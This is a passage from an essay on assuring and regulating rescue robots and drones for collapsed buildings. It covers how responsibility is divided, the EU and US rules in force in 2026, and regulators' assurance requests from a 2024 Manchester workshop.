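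The disagreement narrows once the hazards that can be tested in advance are separated from those that can't. A hose test for water or a radio test behind concrete takes hours, so a service that has had years to run them can't blame the emergency for the lack of results. Testing beforehand can't show what lies beyond a particular bend. It is reasonable to require evidence about the known hazards and to accept a stated doubt about the others when the alternatives are worse. The service can also gain field experience in ruins where nobody is trapped, as the German centre did with its drones in Berlin.

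Questions that take time and do not depend on the site are best settled before a disaster, when an independent reviewer can examine the software version, test results, training and operating envelope without anyone waiting for rescue. Without that approval, the commander would have to assess a neural network in the middle of a rescue. The commander must still judge the particular void on the day, because an approval that tried to cover every collapsed building would be meaningless.

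Responsibility can follow the same division. The manufacturer should answer for the robot's performance inside the envelope and for disclosing known failures. The fire service should answer for choosing the robot, maintaining it and training people to use it. The commander should answer for the decision to send it, given what the engineer and supervisor reported. If the commander knowingly sends it outside the envelope, a short record of the reasons and alternatives would let others judge that choice fairly.

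A manufacturer could abuse this arrangement by defining the envelope so narrowly that almost every real collapse falls outside it, leaving the commander with nearly all the blame. Before buying the robot, the service should ask how many voids from past disasters would have fallen inside the envelope. If very few would have, the robot isn't much use for rescue, whatever its test scores.

### The rules in 2026

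In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still covers a ground robot that goes on sale in 2026. The manufacturer must assess the risks, keep a technical file and apply the CE mark. The directive exempts machinery specially built for military or police purposes, but not for fire and rescue. The new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 and requires outside assessment when certain systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning perform safety functions. It is debatable whether this includes a network that the manufacturer freezes before sale.

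The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. Whether a robot counts as high-risk will depend on its function. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. That category might cover software that ranks voids for crews to search, but it is harder to apply to a detector that only marks people in a video.

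The Act also contains an emergency exemption from the usual assessment before use. A civil protection authority responding to a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life may start using a high-risk system without prior authorisation, provided it requests authorisation without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system and discard the results. Duties under other laws still apply.

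EU aviation law generally excludes search-and-rescue and firefighting flights under a member state's control, so national rules govern those drones unless the state opts into the EU system. The exclusion may not cover a volunteer group flying on its own. In the United States, the FAA rules and fast approvals described for Kerrville apply to small drones. A pilot flying under the ordinary small-drone rules may depart from them as far as an in-flight emergency requires, but a disaster on the ground doesn't by itself count as one. The United States has no general federal approval scheme for ground robots comparable to CE marking, but workplace-safety law protects many crews.

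The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a manufacturer could be liable for injuries caused by a faulty update. None of these laws determines whether a commander should send a legally sold robot into a particular void.

### What regulators asked for in Manchester

On 2 September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers and engineers at the University of Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. The six bodies covered workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) groups the bodies' answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so readers can't tell which body made which request.

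Many of the participants' requests would apply to the rescue robot. They wanted assurance cases to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and to state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They asked for simulation and physical tests, starting in controlled places, and for evidence that the safety system is independent of the AI. They also raised the problem of using a robot for tasks beyond its original safety limits, as happened when a bomb-disposal robot entered the wet tunnel at Pike River.

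The organisations' requests about human control are harder to combine. They wanted proof that operators can intervene when necessary, but the discussion groups also wanted robots to manage failures without human help. A robot in a void under the rubble needs both abilities, because its radio may work at the entrance and fail after the first bend.

The groups discussed railways, nuclear sites, underwater structures and drones that look for fires. The nuclear group wanted safety claims limited to the autonomous parts of the system, and warned that mapping errors could lead to missed inspections. This danger is similar to that of a rescue robot overlooking a casualty. The participants also wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's function, but the report gives no acceptable failure rates or sufficient numbers of trials.

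Even in the nuclear example, the environment was more predictable than a collapsed building. The imagined robot would receive a detailed map of its inspection points before it entered, and radiation in the room would stay stable while it worked.
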